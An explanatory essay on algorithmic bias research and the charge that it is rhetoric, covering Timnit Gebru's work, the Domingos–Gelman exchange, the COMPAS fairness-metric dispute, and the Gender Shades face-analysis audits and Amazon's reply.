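# Algorithmic Bias Research, the Charge That It Is Rhetoric, and the Case of Timnit Gebru

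## What algorithmic bias means and what it means to call its study rhetoric

Algorithmic bias is an unjustified or harmful systematic difference in how a computer system treats different groups of people, or in how well it works for them. The idea is older than current AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed one of Bank of America's first computer systems in the early 1950s, argued that computerised banking let large institutions reinforce existing hierarchies, as Abeba Birhane recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups", a definition Ghosh and Wilson (2025) quote in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*. "Systematically" excludes random error, while "unfairly" introduces a moral judgement, and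 most of the dispute is about that second word.

Two hypothetical cases show the common forms of algorithmic bias. The first is unequal performance. Suppose a dictation app gets 4 words in 100 wrong for speakers whose accent dominates its training recordings, and 15 in 100 wrong for speakers from a region the recordings barely cover. A doctor from that region who dictates patient notes gets a worse tool for the same price. The second is stereotyping. Suppose an image generator, asked for 100 pictures of a nurse, produces 99 women in a country where one nurse in eight is a man. The pictures reinforce a stereotype and greatly exaggerate how rare male nurses are, even though the software has not malfunctioned.

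### Bias in statistics and in learning

Statisticians also use the word "bias", but without moral judgement. Statistical bias is a consistent error in an estimate, calculated as the estimate's average over many samples minus the true value. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams heavy is biased in this sense.

A system can be biased in the statistical sense but not the moral one, or the reverse. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, treat every bias as a deviation from some standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. In the figures they cite, women held 7.8% of aerospace engineering jobs, far below their share of the population. Whether that is also a moral bias depends on one's view of how jobs ought to be distributed and on how people came to hold them. Danks and London also describe a system that allocates healthcare. Its designers might deliberately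 train it on data that differ from the current population so that it does not preserve an unjust status quo. The system would then be statistically biased but unbiased by the designers' moral standard. Danks and London therefore ask anyone who alleges bias to say which standard they mean.

In machine learning, bias can also mean a preference for some kinds of rule over others, such as simple ones, which a program needs in order to predict anything. Suppose a program has three observations, in which inputs 1, 2 and 3 go with outputs 2, 4 and 6, and must predict the output for 4. A straight line gives 8, but infinitely many curves pass through the same three points, and between them they give every possible answer. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond fit with the training data. Waters and Honenberger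 (2025), who quote him in *AI biases as asymmetries*, conclude that many biases in AI are harmless and some are indispensable. They object to a bias when it makes a system inaccurate, treats people unfairly or breaks a sound procedure. For example, they see no need to fix a prostate cancer model just because it gives more false alarms among men than among women.

So "every learning system is biased" is true in Mitchell's sense, but it doesn't answer the complaint of the doctor with the bad dictation app, who is using the word in a different sense.

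### Timnit Gebru and the research community

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who earned her doctorate at Stanford in 2017 and then worked at Microsoft Research, according to her biography in AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2021). She co-founded Black in AI, a group that works to increase Black people's presence in the field, and co-authored Gender Shades, a 2018 test of commercial face-analysis products. She then co-led Google's Ethical AI team until her contested exit in December 2020, which Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022) describes as a public firing. By 2023 she was running DAIR, a research institute she founded, according to the Ford Foundation's *On What Matters* (2023). The community around her draws on computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. One of its main venues is FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which first met in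 2018 as FAT\*.

### Four claims inside one charge

The charge that such work is rhetoric combines four separate claims: that bias researchers assert harm without measuring it, that they impose politics on neutral mathematics, that they give one-sided accounts, and that they dwell on minor harms. A person can make any one of these claims without accepting the others or using the word "rhetoric".

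The charge of assertion without measurement is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the papers. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language software, every one they knew of up to May 2020. They compared the harm each paper gave as its motivation with what its technique measured. Thirty papers cited allocational harms, meaning the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities such as credit and jobs. Only four proposed a way to measure or reduce such a harm. Papers commonly measured stereotyped associations inside a model and then mentioned a résumé filter that might later inherit them.

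That supports the charge, and it came from inside the field, but it does not show that bias researchers measure nothing. Fifty-eight of the papers had techniques aimed at stereotyping. Blodgett and colleagues count stereotyping among representational harms, which portray a group unfavourably or ignore it, and regard it as harmful in its own right. The best evidence against the charge would be a test that reports error rates for each group, that outsiders can repeat, and that could have found equal rates.

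To show that researchers impose politics on neutral mathematics, a critic would need a system whose builders made no value choices. Evidence that the builders had already decided which outcome to predict, or which mistakes are worse, would count against the claim. Blodgett and colleagues concede at the outset that bias research involves values. They call the analysis of bias "an inherently normative process" and fault papers for leaving their values unstated. A value judgement in a bias paper is therefore weak evidence for the charge unless the measured result depends on it. Two people who disagree about whether the dictation app is unjust can still agree on the counts of 4 and 15 errors.

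One-sidedness matters when an author leaves out a result or a rival view that would change the conclusion. An author's strong opinions are not evidence of such an omission. The critic can name the missing result or view, and the author can then point to the page where it appears or show that the conclusion still holds when it is included.

Judging whether a harm is minor requires estimating how many people it affects, how badly, for how long, and compared with what. Some harms are hard to measure this way. A demeaning search result, unlike lost wages, has no unit of measurement, so critics who count only harms with units will find representational harms small because of how they are counting. But a researcher who never estimates the size of a harm has not answered the objection that it is minor.

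### Criticism and dismissal

A critic, however rude, identifies a claim in the work and gives a reason for disputing it that can be checked against evidence. Someone who rejects the work because of its tone, its author or the author's motives, or without addressing any specific claim, is dismissing it, even if politely.

Goldberg's essay *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) responds to a paper by Gebru, Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Goldberg endorsed most of the paper but accused it of taking "one-sided political views" without saying so. He named the section he meant and argued that modeling language as people use it is a legitimate goal, because a model trained without slurs cannot flag them.

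The next day, after exchanges with Gebru and others, Goldberg added a note saying that he had read the section as prescribing how models should behave, but that it could also be read as a list of risks for careful users to weigh. On that second reading, he wrote, the remark about one-sidedness no longer applies. Some readers made this point in the comments. Another objected that researchers who assume bigger models are better never have to label that assumption as a viewpoint. Although Goldberg's charge was that the paper was political, it still counted as criticism because readers could check it against the paper.

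Some criticism is harder to tell apart from dismissal. A reviewer can properly object that a paper on bias omits relevant earlier work. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rigor in AI* that authors who fail to situate their work in past literature leave readers unsure whether they have made any progress. If the missing study retested the same system after an update and found that the gap had closed, the objection damages the paper's central claim. But a reviewer who lists ten titles, cannot say which sentence any of them would change, and recommends rejection anyway is dismissing the paper. The usual remedy for a missing citation is to add it and revise whatever it changes.

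Next, a senior scientist says that a harm is real but small. The scientist has named a claim that evidence could answer, so the remark starts out as criticism. It stays criticism only if the scientist will say how small the harm is, and by what measure. If a login system fails for 1% of its users, and all of them belong to a group that makes up 2% of users, then the system works for 99% of users but locks out half of that group. A scientist who has looked at the second figure and still ranks the problem below others has made an argument that people can contest, while one who relies on seniority instead of a figure has not.

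Finally, a reader might reject a paper because its author campaigns on the issue. This is dismissal, because the error rates don't depend on who computed them. The reader's suspicion can still be useful, though. Olteanu and colleagues hold that values shape which questions researchers ask and which findings they report, and they recommend positionality statements, in which authors disclose the background and commitments behind their work. A reader who learns this way that an author campaigns can check whether the author picked the three worst products out of thirty. Rejecting the paper on the disclosure alone punishes the author's candour and discourages others from disclosing. Readers should treat an author whose employer sells the system under test the same way.

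### The charge from the other side

Gebru herself has used the word "rhetoric" to criticise her own field. In 2021 she gave an invited talk, *Moving beyond the fairness rhetoric in machine learning*, at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In the abstract, she wrote that leaders of various organisations "continue to deny these effects", meaning harms such as worse medical outcomes for Black people, while publishing fairness papers at conferences like ICLR. She compared what the community writes with what happens to people who speak up, including herself, and concluded that the community "needs to move beyond the fairness rhetoric for real tangible change". A talk with nearly the same title at the AIES conference that year made the structural complaint that papers on fairness multiply while academics leave the root causes unaddressed.

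Her accusation differs from the one that bias researchers face, because she said that organisations publish fairness papers instead of changing their conduct, not that the papers are false. By the test above, this is criticism, since evidence could answer it, such as a comparison of what a company's researchers recommend with what the company ships. The abstract does not include that comparison. Anyone who used her point to reject a particular fairness theorem would be dismissing the theorem, just as a reader who rejects a campaigner's error rates is dismissing them.

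Others shared her concerns. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveyed 58 sources that criticise technical fairness research from philosophy, law, feminist studies and other fields. Recurring complaints were that the research reduces fairness to a few metrics and that companies use fairness measures for "ethics washing", a show of ethics that helps them avoid regulation. The survey included only works that present themselves as critiques, so it shows the range of complaints but not how common they are. Birhane reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that some scholars object to the term "algorithmic bias" itself, which they consider an abstraction that makes racism or misogyny more palatable. Some critics therefore find bias research too political, while others think it is not political enough.

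### Talking past each other

Part of the trouble is that researchers use "bias" to mean different things. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, gathered 6,520 articles published after 2000 that use the word. They ran the abstracts through a topic model, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, and kept 18 topics. In some, bias meant discrimination by race or gender. In others it meant a smooth distortion in brain scans, or a number inside a neural network that engineers adjust to make it perform better. The researchers sort these meanings into a technical conception, in which bias is a departure from accuracy, and a sociotechnical one, in which it is a departure from fairness between social groups. They argue that this range of meanings makes it hard for AI researchers to talk to one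 another. Searching by word exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, since a brain-scan specialist and a sociologist can use "bias" differently without disagreeing about anything. The different meanings do cause confusion when both are discussing the same system.

Bias researchers often don't define bias, though definitions would help. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias from four leading venues or organisations over ten years and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of the word. The 155 include papers that gave only a mathematical or technical definition, so a reader who accepts a formula as a definition would say that many of them did define bias. Disagreement about what bias means therefore affects the count itself. Gautam (2025), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, finds that language researchers are just as ready to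 use "reasoning" and "interpretability" without defining them.

"Rigour" has the same problem. In a position paper, Olteanu and colleagues observe that AI researchers mostly take it to mean correct method, such as sound proofs, large benchmarks and enough rival systems for comparison. They want the word to also cover the background knowledge behind a project, the values that guide it, the clarity of its concepts, the reporting of its results and the inferences drawn from them. They have a stake in the matter, since several of them work on bias and one, Margaret Mitchell, co-led the Google team with Gebru. They do answer opponents. To those who think such questions lie outside AI research, they reply that every project already involves choices about which problems matter and what exactly is under study.

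If rigor is defined narrowly, a bias paper built on interviews and an argument about harm looks like rhetoric before anyone has read its claims. Under the broad definition, an accuracy table is unrigorous if it comes with no explanation of what the test measures. A bias paper with flawless statistics also fails the broad definition if it never says who is harmed or how, and Blodgett and colleagues found many such papers.

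## Theory: can a mathematical formula be biased?

Pedro Domingos, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington, has argued that bias researchers impose politics on neutral mathematics. He made the case in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*, published in The Spectator in December 2020 after a Twitter dispute over new ethics requirements at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Much of the article concerns politics and how other researchers treated him, but it also contains an argument about mathematics that readers can judge separately.

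### Domingos's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Machine-learning algorithms are mathematical formulas, and formulas "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status".
2. They therefore cannot be racist or sexist, any more than the equation of a straight line, y = ax + b, can be.
3. Since they contain no bias to remove, anyone who alters one to change a group's results is putting a bias in. "Debiasing" means adding bias.
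4. The altered algorithm does its job worse. A credit-scoring program may turn away more qualified applicants so that it accepts as many women as men, and a parole program may free more dangerous prisoners so that it releases Black and white prisoners in proportion.

Domingos also attacks proposals to ban every variable correlated with race or gender. He writes that such a ban would make machine learning essentially impossible. It would also remove the variables a program needs to separate legitimate grounds for a decision from the ones people want to exclude.

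He concedes that data can be biased, that data scientists can be too, and that a programmer can write an algorithm to do anything. The first concession does a lot of damage, because "algorithm" has two meanings here. One is the procedure that fits a formula to data, such as finding the line that passes closest to a set of points. The other is the fitted formula, with particular numbers in place of a and b, which a bank then uses to score people. The fitting procedure may indeed know nothing about race, but the numbers in the fitted formula come from the data. (Whether data are the only source of bias is a separate question, over which Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru had clashed earlier that year.)

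Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, combine the claim with another by Domingos, that the human brain runs a single "master algorithm" for learning. If people are algorithms and algorithms cannot be biased, then people cannot be biased, which is absurd. The researchers repair the argument by narrowing it to the claim that a general learning algorithm has no social bias before it receives any data. This version is much easier to defend, but it does not show that a trained program is unbiased.

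### Gelman's reply

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, answered in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*. He pointed out that nobody is accusing ax + b of anything, but if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too.

Suppose an entrance test understates one group's skill by 5 points, and a university ranks applicants by 2x + 10, where x is the test score. The formula doubles the shortfall to 10 points for everyone in that group. If the university knew the size of the error, it could debias the test by adding 5 points back to that group's scores before applying the formula. Gelman admits that people seldom know the size of a bias, because if they did, they would usually have corrected it already.

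Gelman thought Domingos was half right. Bias is relative to a model and a setting, so the same number can favour a group in one place and count against it in another. Debiasing can also make things worse, partly because each adjustment adds an input that may be wrong. If the university adds 8 points when the true error is 5, it has created a 3-point bias in the other direction. But Gelman rejected the confidence that existing systems for credit or parole are unbiased and that outsiders cannot improve them, since people chose the systems' structure and inputs.

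### A score computed without the group

Bias can also enter through a and b, even when x is perfectly accurate. An employer might, for example, have records of 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, all equally qualified. A prejudiced manager approved 60 from group A and 30 from group B. Trying to be fair, the employer deletes each applicant's group from the records, then trains a program to predict the manager's decisions. The only input left is the district where each applicant lives. In group A, 80 live in the north and 20 in the south, and in group B the numbers are reversed.

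If the manager ignored districts, the manager approved 48 of the 80 northern applicants in group A (60%) and 6 of the 20 in group B (30%), or 54 of 100. In the south, the manager approved 12 of 20 in group A and 24 of 80 in group B, or 36 of 100. The program fits y = 18x + 36, where y is the percentage approved and x is 1 for the north and 0 for the south. This is Domingos's straight line, and it has no term for the group.

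Group A's average score is 50.4 and group B's is 39.6. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50, it will interview 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The program's gap is 60 percentage points, compared with 30 for the manager.

The district is a proxy variable, an input correlated closely enough with group membership to stand in for it. The records of where the applicants live are accurate. The bias is in the 18, which the program estimated from the manager's decisions.

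In a blog post on linear regression, Stucchio argues that an algorithm with sufficiently informative inputs will correct the bias in them. In the entrance test example, a program that also had each student's group and later grades could detect that one group does better than its test scores predict and raise that group's scores accordingly. Removing the group variable would leave the error in place, which supports Domingos's point about correlated variables.

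The same remedy would not work for the employer, however. If the program had the applicants' group, it would reproduce the manager's 60% and 30% exactly, because it is predicting the manager's decisions. So extra information helps when the outcome in the training data is sound, as the grades were assumed to be, but can do harm when prejudice produced the outcome. Someone has to find out where the data came from to know which case applies.

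### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where courts used the tool in pretrial release decisions. The subtitle of ProPublica's article, *Machine Bias*, included the sentence "And it's biased against blacks."

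Race is not among the 137 questions that the developer, Northpointe, uses to assess defendants. Most of those questions concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score, according to the *Official Response to Science Advances*, which the company issued under its later trading name, equivant. Other items could still act as proxies for race. Tim Brennan, who co-created COMPAS, told ProPublica that leaving out items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, makes the score less accurate.

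ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Of 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, or 45%. Of 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 349 as higher risk, or 23%. The opposite error favoured white defendants, since COMPAS had rated 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

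Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test. A judge who reads a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and on that measure COMPAS treated the groups much alike. Among defendants it rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar argument in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, adding that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for detecting bias in psychological and educational tests. They also objected that the reporters had grouped medium-risk defendants with high-risk ones. That grouping doesn't account for the gap in false alarms, because Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found in the same data that the gap remains at higher cutoffs.

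Each side used a different fairness metric, a formula that defines equal treatment of groups. The table shows how COMPAS did on five such metrics. The calibration figures come from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017), and the rest are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| Metric | What should be equal across groups | Black defendants | White defendants |
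|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Reoffending among people with the same score (here, 7) | 61% | 60% |
| Predictive parity | Reoffending among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Statistical parity | Share of all defendants rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |

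ProPublica also used a regression to adjust for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending, and reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This claim has held up less well. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that the regression mishandled age, on which COMPAS seems to depend heavily. When they allowed for a curved relationship between age and the score, adding race barely improved their predictions of the score.

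They say ProPublica fitted a straight line for age, but the table it published uses three age bands. Their worry still applies, because the middle band runs from 25 to 45 and the median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones, so much of the age difference could have remained within that band. Since the COMPAS formula is secret, nobody outside the company can settle the matter.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, go further and write that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". That is reasonable about the regression but too sweeping about the error rates. Other researchers have reproduced those rates, and Northpointe's choice of metric does not change them.

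### Why both sides' numbers were right

Four quantities describe how well a "higher risk" label works within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

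In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. Among flagged people there are (1 − PPV) false alarms for every PPV correct flags, so the false alarms number pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Divide that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend, and N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova used this equation to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two terms match and the first does not, so the false positive rates have to differ.

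A hypothetical tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool catches 350 of them. For 70% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag 150 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, or 30%. In a group with a base rate of 0.3, it catches 210 of 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, or about 13%. The formula gives the same rates: 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.30, and 3/7 × 3/7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13.

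Equalizing the false positive rates requires giving up something else. Raising the second group's rate to 30% while still catching 210 reoffenders means 210 false positives, so a flag in that group would be right 50% of the time instead of 70%. Lowering the first group's rate to 13% while keeping the PPV at 0.7 means catching only 30% of its reoffenders.

In Broward County, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting the Black base rate into the formula, with the white PPV and FNR unchanged, raises the white false positive rate from 23% to 38%. On this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the white false positive rate of 23% and the Black rate of 45%.

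Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores rather than yes-or-no labels. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the reoffenders in the two groups, and equal average scores for the non-reoffenders. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or the data allow perfect prediction. Relaxing "equal" to "nearly equal" doesn't help much, because the base rates must then be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect.

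The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so a human judge who estimates risk faces the same conflict. The scoring rules it covers have no access to the person's group, but Kleinberg and colleagues note that such a rule can still be biased, which contradicts Domingos's second step.

Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. In Broward County, its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, because the Black defendants were younger on average. Whether this makes the rule unfair is open to argument, but leaving out race isn't enough to make it fair.

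### What "debiasing" costs

Domingos's fourth step, that debiasing makes algorithms perform worse, is partly right. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk model for Broward County that did not use race, and simulated a policy of detaining the riskiest 30% of defendants. Requiring equal false positive rates led to an estimated 7% more violent crime by the people released, and requiring statistical parity led to 9% more. Meeting either requirement meant using different risk thresholds for Black and white defendants, which would probably trigger strict scrutiny in US courts.

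These estimates cover one county and assume a fixed number of detainees. The researchers note that officials could also reduce wrongful detentions by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision. The model also learned from arrests. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, the data understate the risk white defendants pose, though the researchers think the problem is smaller for violent crime.

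The claim does not hold for other kinds of debiasing. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, and correcting for sex would make the tool fairer to women and more accurate. Northpointe sold a version designed for women, but Broward County did not use it. "Debiasing" can mean fixing an error in a score or equalising a rate between groups, and only the second has to reduce accuracy.

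### Choosing a measure

Researchers can define several kinds of bias exactly, measure them, and prove which ones can be absent together, so the field is more mathematical than the charge of politics suggests. But they cannot prove which kind ought to matter most. Chouldechova, whose equation explains the dispute, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who works on mathematical definitions of fairness, was asked in an interview quoted by The New Atlantis who is responsible for making sure that software does not discriminate. She said an ethicist could answer better.

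Either side can also use the choice of measure rhetorically. Hamilton (2019), a law professor who studied the COMPAS dispute as a contest of argument, lists choosing which error to count as the first of the strategies used. ProPublica's subtitle presented unequal error rates as proof of bias without mentioning that a tool could fail that test because the base rates differ. Critics of ProPublica who answered that COMPAS was unbiased because it passed their own test were using the same kind of strategy.

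Supporters of calibration argue that a score of 7 should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Otherwise a judge has a reason to read the scores differently by race. But a calibrated score can still be discriminatory, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with an invented example. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone whose risk exceeds 30%. An official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. Every score is calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately, but carelessness about which data to use could have a similar effect.

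The argument for equal false positive rates is that even calibrated scores can lead to unequal punishment of people who will not reoffend. Chouldechova's analysis considers a court that adds six months to the sentence of everyone COMPAS rated higher risk. Among defendants who would never reoffend, Black defendants would then serve on average about 1.3 months more than white defendants.

The argument changes when a high score brings help instead of punishment. The US federal courts have a risk tool meant to direct support to people under supervision after conviction. If Broward County used COMPAS that way, a false positive would mean offering help to someone who didn't need it, and the stronger complaint might come from the 48% of white reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.

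## Controlled tests of face analysis and language models

In a controlled test, researchers give a system inputs they have chosen and labelled, then compare the results across groups. Such tests are directly relevant to the charge that bias researchers assert harm without measuring it. They suit face software better than risk scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their fairness conditions stop conflicting when prediction is perfect. Nobody can predict reoffending perfectly, but software can come close to perfect at telling photos of men from photos of women, so a vendor can't easily excuse a gap between groups on that task as unavoidable.

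### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Gebru was at Microsoft, which made one of the products. They first examined two photo collections that developers already used for testing. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of the subjects in IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of those in Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were women with darker skin, so a program could misclassify all of them and still score 95.6%.

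They therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries ranked high for women's share of seats, and together they covered both ends of the range of skin colour. Government websites post the portraits under permissive licences. The portraits are also easy for software to analyse, because the subjects pose for the camera with neutral or smiling faces. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

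Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race, because skin colour varies widely within a race and racial categories differ between countries. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and judge cancer risk. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist supplied the final skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. A label based on a photo can easily be one type off, but with only two groups, such an error matters only between types III and IV. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used two gender labels because the products offered only two.

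In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They included Face++ because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems tended to work better on their own populations. The table shows the percentage of each group that each product misclassified.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
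|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the collection but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. Comparing results only by skin type or only by gender would have hidden this. Face++, for example, did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. The gaps are too large to be due to chance. The collection had about 271 darker-skinned women, so the sampling error on Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for them is roughly 5 percentage points either way.

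Buolamwini and Gebru call their accuracy figures "positive predictive value", the measure Northpointe relied on in the COMPAS dispute. This label is wrong, but the error rates are unaffected. The figures are consistent with the group sizes only if each one is the share of that group's faces that the product classified correctly. For example, Microsoft's error rates of 20.8% for 271 darker-skinned women and 6.0% for 318 darker-skinned men give about 75 mistakes among 589 people, or 13%, which matches the error rate the researchers report for darker skin.

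A more serious worry is that poor photos might have caused the errors. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were sharp and consistent and showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there, IBM 33.1% and Face++ 36.0%. No product misclassified more than 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men. All three labelled the lighter-skinned women correctly, and only Face++ had false positive figures that might indicate a problem with that group.

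The South African check included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Zero mistakes among 27 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, though even that rate would leave a wide gap. The researchers do not claim to know the cause, but they suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training photos.

"Gender Shades" directly measures a difference in error rates, with a method that could have found equal rates. It does not measure the harm described in its introduction, in which police software matches the wrong face and someone is falsely accused, because the programs it tests label gender and do not match faces. Buolamwini and Gebru call for further work to find out whether the gaps persist in other tasks. Blodgett and colleagues later found the same mismatch in papers on language, between the harms that motivated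 the research and what it measured.

### The repeat audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company. The three original companies had received the Gender Shades results in December 2017, two months before the public release, and all had since updated their products. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

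| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

For the three original companies, errors on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall errors fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. This kind of debiasing corrects mistakes, and here it made the products more accurate, contrary to Domingos's general claim. The result also weakens the photography objection, because the new versions were tested on the same portraits.

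It is less certain that the audit caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of progress can't be compared with that of the companies Gender Shades named. The companies might also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait, since the paper explained how to rebuild the collection, even though the researchers had not shared it.

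Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reported that IBM's contact with Buolamwini informed a new database of one million images for studying the diversity of faces. IBM took the photos from Flickr without giving the people who uploaded them a chance to consent to that use. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) set out five ethical concerns about auditing commercial face software, and warned that well-meant audits can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Buolamwini was also a co-author, so both researchers behind Gender Shades were questioning a method they had helped popularize.

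### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition is Amazon's face software. Wood called the audit misleading and accused its authors of amplifying false conclusions through the news media, but he raised specific points that readers can check.

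His main objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Facial analysis estimates attributes of a face, such as gender or the presence of glasses, and customers mostly use it to search photo catalogues. Facial recognition compares faces to check whether they belong to the same person, which is what police want when they look for a suspect. Wood said the two features rely on different technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about newspapers. It added that the study hardly mentioned facial recognition, although Wood quoted the study as seeking to "expose performance vulnerabilities in commercial facial recognition products".

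Twenty-six researchers defended the audit in an open letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they argued that bias in one kind of face system is cause for concern about the other. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports that Buolamwini made a similar case and added that police can use gender labels to narrow a search. The evidence supported little more than concern, because a 31% error rate in labelling gender does not measure how often Rekognition matches the wrong person.

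Wood also complained that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and customers can discard answers that fall below a score they choose. The researchers used no threshold and took the likelier gender. A threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, compared with 16.97% in the audit, because it counted only answers with more than 99% confidence.

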